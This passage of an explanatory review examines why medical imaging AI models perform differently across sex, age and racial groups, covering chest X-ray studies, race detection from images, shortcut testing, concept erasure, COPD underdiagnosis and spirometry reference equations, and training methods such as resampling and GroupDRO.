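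The results do not fit the breast-shadow theory. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, models did better on men in the NIH data whatever the mix of men and women in the training set, but better on women in CheXpert. When the team cut off the bottom two fifths of every image to remove the breasts, performance fell slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. They also tested the pneumothorax models trained on each collection on images from the other. The large gap between men and women appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, regardless of where the training images came from.

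Weng and colleagues conclude that some unidentified feature of the datasets drives the sex gaps more than anatomy does. Cropping leaves other physical differences in place, such as chest size, but these should not reverse direction between hospitals either. The NIH gap may depend on how researchers choose the test images. Lotfinia's team used the full NIH test set and found no significant sex difference in AUC in any of 54 models. Across five collections, the team found significant differences only in PadChest, from Spain, where they appeared in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight detected an enlarged heart, and they did so better in women.

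Differences in appearance are a better explanation for age gaps. More than half of Lotfinia's models ranked patients significantly better in some age groups than in others, even within hospitals. The 2021 team had written that it would not expect the same AUC in every group, because the difficulty of a diagnosis often varies with age. The 2025 segmentation study also found differences in anatomy between age groups. When its researchers balanced the training data so that hard cases were no longer concentrated in one age group, the gap did not change. One would expect this if the images from one age group are harder to learn from in some way that a count of hard cases doesn't capture.

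### Three disparities, each fair or unfair

Jones and Glocker, two of the critique's three authors, later set out a more general scheme with other colleagues in *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023). They divide the information in a medical image into signs of the disease and signs of the patient's group. They call a dataset unbiased if, once the signs of disease are known, the signs of the group add no information about the label. A dataset can fail this test in three ways. The disease may be more common in one group (a prevalence disparity), it may look different between groups (a presentation disparity), or people may label it by different standards in different groups (an annotation disparity).

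Each disparity can be fair or unfair. One proposed rough test is to imagine an unbiased hospital and ask whether the difference would still exist there.

| Disparity | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears to be in each racial group |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their tissue differs in density | Clinics in one area refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease than clinics in another |
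| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when deciding whether a bone scan shows osteoporosis or a similar disease | Software labels scans from written reports and makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English |

When the difference is fair, Jones and colleagues recommend standard training, sometimes with the patient's age or sex as an extra input. For an unfair difference in prevalence, a developer can collect more data, rebalance the existing data or train the model to ignore signs of which group a patient belongs to. For an unfair difference in labelling, someone usually has to label the images again. For an unfair difference in presentation, they know of no general solution except better data.

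The fair and unfair examples in each row can produce identical records. If one group has half as much recorded disease as another, the data look the same whether the disease is rarer in that group or its patients can't get an appointment. Training a model to ignore race may correct the skin clinic's bias, but training one to ignore age would make it worse at predicting Alzheimer's disease. Jones and colleagues conclude that no remedy or fairness measure can work for every kind of bias, and that anyone who chooses one assumes something about the cause, whether or not they say so.

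Their rough test gives an awkward answer when poverty, pollution or poor housing makes some groups sicker. The extra illness would still be there in a hospital that treated everyone equally, so the test would count it as a fair difference, although few people would call its origin fair. This is probably the right answer for a diagnostic model, since ignoring the extra illness would mean missing it, but "fair" here describes only what the model should learn.

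Experiments with planted biases support the view that the remedy depends on the cause. In the artificial brain scans, the planted bias was a difference in prevalence. Stanley and colleagues gave extra weight in training to the rarer combinations, such as ill patients without the marker, so that the marker no longer predicted the disease. This reduced the gaps in sensitivity and false positives to less than one percentage point. They also tried training the network until it could no longer recognise the marker. When the marker was close to the diseased region, this left gaps of 12 and 16 points, perhaps because removing information about the marker also removed some information about the disease.

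To test the effect of an annotation disparity, Jones and Glocker took 11 combinations of dataset and patient trait, such as sex in MIMIC-CXR or age in a collection of skin images, and relabelled a random 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy. They trained disease models on the altered labels and tested them on the original ones. When the groups were hard to tell apart from the images (AUC below 0.9), the false labels did not significantly harm performance, because the models had to apply the same rule to everyone and the correctly labelled patients outnumbered the mislabelled ones. When the groups were easy to tell apart, as they are in chest X-rays, accuracy tended to fall in the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

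Jones and Glocker also tested methods that remove signs of the group from a model's internal features, using all three types of planted bias. On average, these methods helped the disadvantaged group when the groups were easy to tell apart, but made the model substantially less accurate for both groups when the groups were not. The results also varied widely with the type of bias, which they regard as initial evidence that the cause determines whether such a method works.

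## Fourth explanation: the model infers race, age or sex and relies on it

Neural networks can detect a patient's race from an X-ray with few mistakes, although radiologists do not expect to see it there. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and Emory University in Atlanta to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or white. The AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from a different one. Networks could also distinguish Black from white patients on chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the neck.

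A disease model that receives only the image could therefore still treat racial groups differently. If it gave every Black patient slightly lower disease scores, for example, it would miss more of those who are ill.

### What gives race away

Gichoya and colleagues tested several simple explanations for the result.

| What the model had to work with | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index only | 0.55 |
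| Diagnoses only | At most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build combined | 0.65 |
| X-rays labelled "no finding" | 0.94 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, toned down | 0.94 to 0.96 |

A ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole, so the signal was not confined to any one part. It remained even after filtering so heavy that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. However, after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest. Balancing the data may also have left fewer images to train on, which could have lowered the AUC.

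In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) gave models only a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, and the models could still detect race. This suggests that the models can use overall brightness and contrast, which depend both on the patient's body and on how the hospital takes and processes the image.

Heart ultrasound gave a different result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks predicted age and sex accurately at more than one institution, but predicted race less accurately and not reliably across institutions. The researchers concluded that their networks were detecting other characteristics that differ between racial groups, rather than race itself.

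### How the hospital takes the picture

The machine, the exposure and the patient's position all affect an X-ray image. Patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from back to front, while those too ill to stand are often X-rayed from front to back with a portable machine at the bedside. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026), an analysis of 112,104 NIH X-rays, found that front-to-back images had higher odds of showing fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and several other findings, after adjustment for age and sex. A model could learn to associate front-to-back images with illness. It would then tend to miss disease in any group whose ill patients more often stand for their X-rays.

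Lotter (2024), as summarised in *RadDiff* (2026), links underdiagnosis to the way hospitals acquire X-rays, which makes some racial groups' images look less abnormal, so models overlook disease. RadDiff is a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. Its developers trained a network on 15,000 X-rays split equally between white, Asian and Black patients, then used RadDiff to compare images of white and Asian patients. They concluded that the network underdiagnosed Asian patients because it relied on cues unrelated to anatomy. But describing how the images differ does not prove which difference the network uses. Proving that would require changing the cue in the images and checking whether the predictions change.

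There is also evidence that differences in image acquisition don't fully explain these results. Gichoya's networks still identified race when all the images came from one type of machine or one hospital. Most of Lotfinia's models still had a racial gap in false alarms among patients X-rayed from the same direction. But neither test rules out differences in exposure or image processing on the same machine.

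### Four claims and the evidence for each

The conclusion that recognising race makes a model miss disease in Black patients depends on four separate claims, so showing that a network can recognise race is not enough to establish it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The disease model's internal features contain information about the patient's group | A simple classifier can predict the group from those features |
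| The disease prediction uses that information | Removing the information changes the predictions |
| The use has no clinical justification | The group adds nothing real about the risk of disease, or the link between them fails among the patients the model will serve |
| The use causes the performance gap | Removing the information narrows the gap |

Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that produce different outcomes for different groups. Their experiments did not test this, because they trained the networks to predict race. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes later research on 3,456 models. Models that encoded demographics more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups, but this correlation can't establish that the encoding causes the gaps.

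Some group information doesn't help a model predict disease. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) treat an attribute as a likely shortcut only if it can be detected from the data and also helps predict the label. In 25,331 skin images, they found that skin colour was fairly easy to detect but carried practically no information about whether a lesion was malignant. The attributes that scored highest on both measures were the image's height, its width and the year it was taken, which probably reflect the camera or clinic used. They estimated that a model relying on one of these attributes could lose about 0.2 in AUC on data where the attribute was no longer linked to malignancy.

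### Why a successful probe proves little

Researchers usually test whether a model encodes demographic information by training a probe. In a DenseNet-121, for example, the last layer combines 1,024 internal features into disease scores. A researcher replaces that layer with a new one and trains it to predict race, keeping the rest of the network fixed. If it succeeds, the features contain information about race.

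Glocker and colleagues showed how little follows from this. They probed four versions of the network on CheXpert images.

| What the network had learned from | AUC, white | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Chest X-rays of white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Photographs of everyday objects | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random settings) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

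The probe gave the same result on a network that had never processed an X-ray before the test, so it can't show that the disease model learned to recognise race. It also can't show that the disease scores depend on race, because the new layer may use features that the original layer gave no weight. A failed probe, however, would be good evidence that a model does not use race.

The team then compared error rates, using a cut-off that gave a 20% false-positive rate over all patients. For "no finding", where a false positive is an ill patient called healthy, the rate among Black patients was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. After the team resampled the test scans to even out age and disease prevalence, the rates fell to 20% and 21%. Testing each model on the other hospital's patients left the original rates unchanged. Much of this gap therefore seems to come from who is in the test set,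 although both models could also have learned the same bias from their own hospital's data.

For fluid around the lungs, however, the models still caught fewer cases among Black patients than among white patients after resampling (72% versus 78% in CheXpert, and 80% versus 85% in MIMIC-CXR). Black patients also had fewer false alarms, which suggests that their scores were lower overall. In CheXpert but not MIMIC-CXR, the model also ranked Black patients less accurately, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.87 for white patients.

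To find out whether race explained this, Glocker and colleagues plotted the directions in which the disease model's features varied most. Younger patients visibly clustered near "no finding". The plots showed no visible pattern by race or sex, though statistical tests detected a shift in Black patients' scores for fluid. The team found no strong evidence that the model used race, but warned that such plots can miss weak associations.

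### Turning the encoding up and down

A more direct test is to vary how much a model's features reveal about a patient's race, age or sex, and measure how the gap changes. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained 125 models to detect fluid around the lungs in the NIH chest X-rays and also to predict the patient's age. Training rewarded features that revealed age in some models and penalised them (a form of adversarial training) in others. If models that encode age more strongly consistently have larger age gaps, they are probably using age as a shortcut.

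In the original data, patients with fluid were on average three years older than those without, and the correlation was weak (0.22). The team then widened the age difference to 11 years by removing some older patients without fluid and some younger patients with it. The correlation rose to 0.67, and suppressing age roughly halved the unfairness but slightly reduced accuracy. When the two groups' ages matched, the team detected no correlation.

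How strongly a model encoded age was, by itself, almost no guide to its fairness. Among models whose features could be used to predict age to within about nine years, error rates differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the age-matched data and by 47% after training on the altered data.

Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut based on race. Among models for detecting an enlarged heart in CheXpert, those that encoded race more strongly treated Black and white patients less equally (a correlation of 0.47), and some fairer versions were as accurate as the original. This is better evidence than any probe provides that information about race can contribute to a gap. However, the method detects whether a shortcut exists, not how much of the gap it causes.

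The test can also provide evidence against this explanation. A skin model encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, who rarely have it. But varying how strongly the model encoded age did not consistently change the gap, so something else was probably responsible, such as acne looking different in older skin.

### Erasing age, sex and race

Linear concept erasure removes information about an attribute, such as race, age or sex, from the network's features after the network has produced them. It deletes every direction in the features that a linear model, which only adds up weighted numbers, could use to predict the attribute.

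Suppose each X-ray has only two features, unrelated to each other. The first averages 4 in patients under 40 and 2 in older patients, while the second averages 3 in both groups. Erasure gives every patient the same value for the first feature and leaves the second unchanged. This prevents a linear model from distinguishing the age groups, but it also removes any signs of disease that the first feature held.

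Askari and Golnari audited three foundation models. For two of them, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, they erased age, sex and race together from the features of CheXpert images and trained new disease classifiers on what was left. The table gives the difference in underdiagnosis rate relative to the largest group, in percentage points.

| Group | Compared with | BiomedCLIP, before → after | RAD-DINO, before → after |
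|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | Ages 60 to 80 | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| Ages 40 to 60 | Ages 60 to 80 | 8.6 → 3.5 | 6.9 → 5.1 |
| Black patients | White patients | 9.5 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 9.6 |

The gap for under-40s shrank by two thirds in one model and a quarter in the other. The racial gap halved in BiomedCLIP, though that could be chance, and hardly changed in RAD-DINO. Men and women had almost the same rate before and after. AUC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

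This is evidence that age information contributes to the age gap, but it has limits. The results come from three training runs per model and one hospital's images. Askari and Golnari erased race, age and sex together, so the effect may not come from age alone. The gap may also have narrowed partly because the models now miss more illness in 60-to-80-year-olds. The erasure was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still predict sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's features, and age and race to some extent.

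Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, seem at first to contradict the audit. They removed one attribute at a time from the features of six models on MIMIC-CXR images and retrained the disease classifiers. Sex was the easiest attribute to infer from the features (AUC 0.94), but removing it lowered the AUC for detecting disease by less than 0.001. Removing race, which had an AUC of 0.83, lowered it by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to infer, at 0.77, yet removing it lowered disease detection by 0.018. Removing race narrowed the average racial gap in AUC only from 0.071 to 0.070, and removing age together with two heart conditions did not narrow the age or sex gaps.

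The two studies measured different gaps, though. Kim's method subtracts the average difference between groups, so it shifts the features of every Black patient by the same amount. This shift barely affects the AUC within the group, but it can change the underdiagnosis rate at a shared cut-off. Both results would make sense if the models use group information mainly to raise or lower a whole group's scores.

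### When using age is right

If a model does use age, that may be medically appropriate. Enlarged hearts and fluid in the chest are more common in older people, and a doctor takes this into account when a shadow on the film is ambiguous. In Kim's experiments, removing age lowered AUC by 0.012, far more than removing sex or race did. Brown and colleagues similarly argue that a model may serve patients worse if it ignores sex for breast cancer or skin tone for melanoma.

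The audit contains weak evidence of this. BiomedCLIP's underdiagnosis rate was 2.7 points lower for patients aged 80 and over than for those aged 60 to 80 before erasure, but 3.5 points higher afterwards. One likely reason is that the model could no longer tell how old these patients were, so it couldn't take their higher risk into account.

A model that relies on age does worse for patients whose condition is unusual for their age, such as a 30-year-old with fluid around the lungs. Brown and colleagues therefore call an effect of age a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. This rule is sensible, but the result depends on which data are used to measure accuracy. In their altered dataset, the link between age and fluid was mostly artificial, yet the model's AUC on similarly altered data rose from 0.88 to 0.90. A developer who tested only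 on such data would have concluded that age was helping. To tell a real risk factor from a quirk of the records, the developer needs data on patients from the place where the model will be used, with diagnoses that don't share that quirk.

Race is harder to defend as a risk factor, and Brown and colleagues suggest that any use of it is probably a shortcut. But Kim and colleagues found that race was associated with chest findings largely through other illnesses, particularly heart disease. A model whose scores differ by race may be responding to heart damage visible on the X-ray, and training it to ignore everything that correlates with race could make it miss that damage.

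## COPD: a disease on which the explanations can be compared

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is lasting damage to the airways and air sacs of the lungs, most often from smoking, that makes it hard to breathe out. A cheap breathing test can detect it even when no doctor has suspected it. Researchers can therefore count how many cases are missing from each group's medical records, which they can rarely do for findings on a chest X-ray.

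The test for COPD is spirometry, in which the patient takes a deep breath and blows it out as hard as possible into a machine. The machine records the volume of air that comes out in the first second (FEV1) and the total volume that comes out (FVC). In COPD the air leaves slowly, so FEV1 falls relative to FVC.

Doctors usually diagnose COPD when FEV1 divided by FVC is below 0.70 after the patient has inhaled a drug that opens the airways. This ratio uses only the patient's own measurements, but doctors grade severity by percent predicted, which is the patient's FEV1 as a percentage of the FEV1 expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Under the international GOLD system, 80% or more is stage 1 (mild), 50% to 79% is stage 2, 30% to 49% is stage 3 and anything lower is stage 4. The expected value comes from a reference equation, and some of these equations include race.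 Under some guidelines, doctors also use a reference equation to set the cutoff for the ratio, in place of the fixed 0.70.

### Who goes undiagnosed

Mamary, Stewart and Kinney (2018), in *Race and gender disparities are evident in COPD underdiagnoses across all severities*, used data from COPDGene, a study that recruited about 10,000 current and former smokers at 21 US centres and gave them spirometry. Of these, 4,484 had obstructed airways, and 1,450 of them (32%) reported no earlier diagnosis of COPD, emphysema or chronic bronchitis. This share was 44% among Black participants and 29% among white participants. Black participants were more likely to lack a diagnosis at every level of severity, and the disparity grew with severity.

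Among the undiagnosed, 32% of Black participants and 16% of white participants said a health professional had told them they had asthma. A few may really have had it, because spirometry can't reliably separate long-standing asthma from COPD in heavy smokers.

Among participants with obstruction, then, doctors had diagnosed 56% of those who were Black and 71% of those who were white. A model trained on those diagnoses that could distinguish the groups would understate Black smokers' risk by about a fifth relative to white smokers'. This distortion is much larger than the 8% shortfall in blood cultures among Black emergency patients in Boston.

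Underdiagnosis on this scale could reverse a comparison between groups. *How do deep-learning models generalize across populations?* (Almeida, Norajitra and colleagues, 2024) cites US figures for 2021 that put COPD at 6.2% of Black people and 6.5% of white people. National figures like these mostly count people who report a diagnosis. If doctors across the country missed cases at the COPDGene rates, the true figures would be about 11% for Black people and 9% for white people. These are not reliable estimates, because COPDGene's volunteers don't represent the whole population, but a developer with only the records could not rule them out.

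The evidence on sex is less consistent. In COPDGene, men with obstruction were more likely than women to be undiagnosed at every stage. In an earlier survey, however, US doctors were more likely to diagnose COPD when a hypothetical patient was a man. To explain the COPDGene result, Mamary and colleagues suggest that women may report symptoms earlier and see doctors more often.

Studies elsewhere differ on whether COPD is missed or diagnosed late more often in women than in men. *Detection of COPD in the SUMMIT Study lung cancer screening cohort* reports that, in a British screening programme, men made up 59% of people with undiagnosed COPD and 53% of those with a diagnosis. Black and Asian people were also over-represented among the undiagnosed, but people from deprived areas were not. In four Latin American countries, doctors had missed almost the same share of cases in women (77.2%) as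 in men (76.9%), according to *COPD Underdiagnosis and Misdiagnosis in a High-Risk Primary Care Population*. In Spain, *Sex-Based Disparities in Clinical Burden and Diagnostic Delay in COPD* found that women typically waited 133 days for a diagnosis and men 67, and that women's lung function was worse by then. That study covered 166 patients, all of whom were eventually diagnosed. A developer who assumed that records always understate COPD more in women than in men would often be wrong.

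Spirometry is a better measure of COPD than a doctor's diagnosis, but it can also miss the disease more often in some groups than in others. *Use of the spirometric fixed ratio underdiagnoses COPD* (2023), another COPDGene analysis, found that Black smokers' FVC was reduced by more than their FEV1, which raises the ratio of FEV1 to FVC. For example, a smoker with an FEV1 of 2.4 litres and an FVC of 3.6 litres has a ratio of 0.67, which is below the 0.70 cutoff and counts as COPD. If the same smoker's FVC were 3.3 litres, the ratio would be 0.73 and would not count as COPD, even though the smoker breathes out less air.

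Among participants with normal spirometry, Black smokers had more symptoms than white smokers of the same age, sex and smoking status. They also averaged 1.03 on an index of COPD severity, compared with 0.54 for the white smokers. The researchers had no independent test for COPD, and the Black participants lived in more deprived areas, so other illnesses may explain part of the difference.

### How reference equations treat race

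Black Americans have lower average lung volumes than white Americans of the same age, sex and height. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap comes from harmful exposures such as polluted air, hazardous work and poverty. Using a reference equation with lower normal values for Black patients assumes that the whole gap is harmless.

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) traces how the equations changed. In 1974, a study of asbestos workers proposed a correction factor of 1.132, which in effect lowered the FEV1 expected of a Black person by about 12%. In 1978, the US workplace safety regulator required a similar adjustment in the cotton industry to stop employers from turning away Black applicants because of their readings. Clinics were slower to adopt the practice, and 53% of the 181 US and Canadian laboratories in a 1990 survey made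 no correction.

The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published a set of equations called GLI-2012, with separate versions for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people and an average of these for everyone else. Ten years later the group published GLI-Global, which does not use race. It uses the same data but weights them so that each of the four groups counts equally. The main American and European societies of lung specialists now recommend it for all patients.

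Dropping race might seem to avoid taking a position on harmful exposures. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that it doesn't. Any single standard has to lie somewhere between what GLI-2012 expects of Black patients and what it expects of white patients, and its position implies how much of the gap is damage. They express this as a share:

share = (GLI-Global value − Black value) ÷ (white value − Black value)

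The GLI-Global equation predicts FEV1 from a person's age, sex and height. In data on 9,878 US adults, 2,089 of them Black, its predictions were equivalent to assuming that harmful exposures caused 62% of the Black–white gap in FEV1. The figure for Asian adults was 39%. A figure of 0% would treat the whole gap as normal, while 100% would hold Black patients to the white standard.

For example, a Black man might have an FEV1/FVC ratio of 0.68 and an FEV1 of 2.55 litres. The GLI-2012 equations might predict an FEV1 of about 3.00 litres for him and about 3.50 litres for a white man of the same age and height.

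| Share of the gap treated as damage | Expected FEV1 | Percent predicted | GOLD stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (GLI-2012, Black equation) | 3.00 litres | 85% | 1 |
| 26% | 3.13 litres | 81% | 1 |
| 62% (GLI-Global) | 3.31 litres | 77% | 2 |
| 100% (GLI-2012, white equation) | 3.50 litres | 73% | 2 |

The 26% comes from an earlier study by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others, which estimated the share of the Black–white gap explained by social and environmental conditions. The estimate for Asian adults was 7%. By that measure, GLI-Global overcorrects. But such a study can count only recorded exposures, so the true share may be higher. The 62% follows from giving four groups equal weight, so it isn't evidence about exposures.

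### One patient, several consequences

The man in the table has COPD by the 0.70 ratio whichever equation his doctor uses. Switching from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global makes it look moderate instead of mild, which helps him in some ways and hurts him in others.

- **Treatment.** A worse grade can qualify him for stronger drugs or closer follow-up. But if he developed lung cancer, a lower percentage could also count against surgery.
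- **Disability pay.** The American Medical Association's 2008 guide treats an FEV1 of 65% to 79% of predicted as the mildest class of impairment. At 77% he falls within it, and at 85% he does not.
- **Work.** One US standard for firefighters disqualifies people whose FEV1 is below 80% of predicted if their ratio is also below 0.75. He would pass under GLI-2012 and fail under GLI-Global.

White patients see the opposite changes, because GLI-Global predicts lower normal lung function for them than GLI-2012 did. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the switch gave 22.8% of Black patients a more severe grade of lung impairment and 19.3% of white patients a less severe one, while almost no one in either group moved the other way.

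These changes also affect the labels in hospital records. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* reports that the Boston hospital group and the University of California, San Francisco have recently moved to GLI-Global, and that other health systems are doing the same. A model trained to predict severity on records from before and after such a switch would have two definitions of "moderate" in its training labels. Labels based only on the plain 0.70 ratio would keep the same definition throughout.

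Adibi and Sadatsafavi connect the dispute to the conflict between fairness criteria. GLI-2012 percentages average about the same in every racial group, which resembles demographic parity and suits employment testing. Under GLI-Global, a given percentage indicates a similar outlook for Black and white patients, which resembles calibration within groups and suits clinical care. A single percentage cannot have both properties as long as average lung volumes differ between racial groups.

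How well each equation predicts illness and death is, on its own, a poor test of which is better. For deaths within ten years, the AUC was 0.60 with GLI-2012 and 0.64 with GLI-Global, but 0.79 with a deliberately unrealistic equation that assigned everyone the same expected FEV1, presumably because FEV1 falls with age and older people are more likely to die. Changes in patients' lung function over time are more informative. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* found that Black patients whom GLI-Global reclassified from normal to abnormal later had much the same FEV1 trajectory as Black patients whom both equations classified as abnormal. This supports the reclassification, though the evidence comes from a single centre.

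### A test on CT scans

Almeida and colleagues trained neural networks to detect COPD in the chest CT scans of 7,549 COPDGene participants (5,240 white and 2,309 Black), nearly all current or former smokers. Because the white participants were older, the team also selected a white group that resembled the Black group in age, sex and years of smoking. They trained each model on four sets: everyone, Black participants only, matched white participants only, and an equal mix of Black and matched white participants. They tested each trained version on 578 Black and 579 matched white participants.

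Three of the six methods were supervised, meaning that the network learned directly from scans labelled as COPD or healthy. The other three were self-supervised and worked in stages:

1. The network learned to describe small regions of lung without using any diagnosis. It did this by learning to give similar descriptions to regions that belong together, such as two altered copies of the same one.
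2. A second model learned which descriptions are typical of healthy regions, using people with normal lung function.
3. Each region of a new scan received an anomaly score, which was higher the less it resembled healthy lung. The patient's score combined those of the regions.

Six methods, four training sets and two test groups gave 48 AUCs. The team used a regression to separate the effect of each choice.

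| Comparison | Difference in AUC, in points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised instead of self-supervised | −18.9 | Yes |
| Trained on matched white participants instead of everyone | −4.1 | Yes |
| Trained on Black participants instead of everyone | −1.5 | No |
| Trained on the equal mix instead of everyone | 0.0 | No |
| Tested on matched white instead of Black participants | +0.5 | No |

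The choice of method mattered far more than the patient's race. All three self-supervised methods also used anomaly detection and none of the supervised ones did, so the 19-point difference may have little to do with labels. The comparison therefore can't show that self-supervised methods avoid biases in the labels, as Almeida and colleagues suggest. Averaging across the six methods can also hide racial differences within them. The supervised models had a higher AUC for Black participants whatever the training set, and this difference was largest after training on everyone.

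The team also compared the anomaly scores of Black and white participants with the same health status. With the simplest self-supervised method, SimCLR, the scores did not differ significantly. With a variant called NNCLR, the scores of healthy Black and healthy white participants differed with every training set. A third method, which restricted NNCLR to comparing regions from the same patient and lobe of the lung, had the highest AUC when trained on everyone. Its scores also differed between the two healthy groups, except when it was trained on the equal mix. Among participants with COPD, the scores differed in only one of the twelve comparisons.

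### What the scans reveal about each explanation

If a shortage of Black patients caused a gap, training on white patients alone should have reduced performance most for Black patients. The regression showed no significant sign of this, although two of the three self-supervised methods tended to do slightly better on whichever group they had trained on. The full training set was more than three times as large as either single-group set, so part of the 4-point drop may come from having fewer scans.

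The effect of biased diagnoses is harder to judge. Every participant had spirometry, so the labels did not depend on a doctor suspecting COPD, as they would in routine care. These better labels may have removed the racial gap, but Lotfinia's chest X-ray models had no significant racial gap in AUC either, even though they were trained on ordinary hospital labels. Many of those models did have a racial gap in false alarms.

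COPDGene has both kinds of label, so researchers could train one network on the diagnoses that participants reported and an identical one on their spirometry. They could then compare how many Black and white participants with obstruction each network missed. If the racial gap appeared only in the first network, the reported diagnoses would be its cause.

Healthy Black and white participants received different anomaly scores, which could produce the same kind of gap in false alarms that Lotfinia's team found. The difference may not come from a flaw in the model. In the test set, 80% of Black participants still smoked, compared with 50% of the matched white participants, and the groups could not be matched by study site. Some of the Black smokers classed as healthy may also have had lung disease that the 0.70 ratio missed. If those smokers had the higher scores, some of the apparent false alarms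 would be correct.

Black patients also tend to have less emphysema on CT than white patients with equally poor lung function. Networks that relied mainly on emphysema should therefore have detected COPD less well in Black patients, but on average they did not.

The study did not test whether the networks recognised race or used it. Using race could have improved their predictions, because 51% of COPDGene's white participants had COPD by the 0.70 ratio, compared with 30% of its Black participants. Part of that difference may come from recruitment, because COPDGene deliberately enrolled extra people who already had a COPD diagnosis, and doctors diagnose COPD less often in Black patients. A network that used race could therefore have learned a pattern created by recruitment, and it would underestimate Black patients' risk in a clinic.

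### Sex gaps in smaller studies

In *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko (2021) describe a simple model for family doctors in Pune, India. It predicts COPD from a questionnaire and a hand-held meter that measures how fast a person can blow out. Of the 320 participants, 47 had COPD. A chest physician diagnosed each participant after a full set of lung tests, so missed diagnoses are an unlikely cause of any gap.

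The AUC was 0.94 for women and 0.89 for men. A shortage of one sex in the training data did not seem to explain the gap, because the AUCs hardly changed when the team reduced women's share of the data from 50% to 12.5%. Fletcher and colleagues point to smoking instead. About 55% of the men smoked and none of the women did, so the women were more alike and perhaps easier to classify. The model also did somewhat better for richer patients, who smoked less. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by comparing non-smoking men with women. The gap itself may be due to chance, because all 1,000 repeats of the analysis used the same few dozen COPD patients.

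The team then chose the cut-off at which men and women had equal error rates. Accuracy was about 89% for both, which was slightly lower than before for women.

*Mitigating Sex Bias in Audio Data-driven COPD and COVID-19 Breathing Pattern Detection* (Pfeifer, Vhaduri and Dietz, 2024) describes a model for distinguishing COPD from COVID-19 by the sound of a deep breath. The model had a false-negative rate of 12% for women and 8% for men. Using a separate cut-off for each sex lowered both rates to between 4% and 5%.

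These figures come from only 29 people with COPD, eight of them women. The team cut each person's recording into seven two-second clips, so each woman supplied an eighth of the women's COPD clips, and errors on one or two voices could account for the whole gap. The model's task also did not include distinguishing people with COPD from healthy people. Because the COPD and COVID-19 recordings came from different collections, the model may have learned to recognise the recording conditions instead of the disease.

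## Training methods meant to close the gap

Developers who can't get better labels or data from more patients can still change how they train a model on the data they have. Several types of methods do this by changing the quantity that training minimises, and each suits a particular cause of the gap.

### Standard training

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. It is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. If the model gave that answer a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11, and if it gave 50%, the loss is 0.69. Standard training minimises the average loss over all patients.

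Suppose 900 patients come from one group, with an average loss of 0.3, and 100 come from another, with an average loss of 0.6. The overall average is 0.33. Lowering the larger group's loss by 0.01 improves this average as much as lowering the smaller group's by 0.09. If the model can't do both, standard training favours the larger group.

### Resampling and reweighting

Resampling repeats the smaller group's images until every group makes up the same share of the training data. Reweighting multiplies the smaller group's losses instead. In the example, either method changes the average to 0.45, and an improvement of 0.01 then counts equally in both groups. This helps if the model performs worse for the smaller group because standard training gave that group too little weight. But repeating 100 patients nine times adds no new patients, and a large network may memorise them.

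Resampling has produced some of the better results. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) compared several methods for training networks that outline the heart on MRI scans. Only oversampling significantly improved results for Black patients. It raised the median overlap between the networks' outlines and the reference outlines by 0.045, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Results for other ethnic groups also improved.

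The systematic review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) describes a chest X-ray study by Jackson, Yan and Malin. Oversampling based on prevalence cut the racial gap in missed disease from about 8.4 percentage points to 2.1, with little change in AUC. Adding synthetic images to the same data cut the gap by only about a tenth.

### GroupDRO: minimising the worst group's loss

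Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version for large neural networks. It works as follows:

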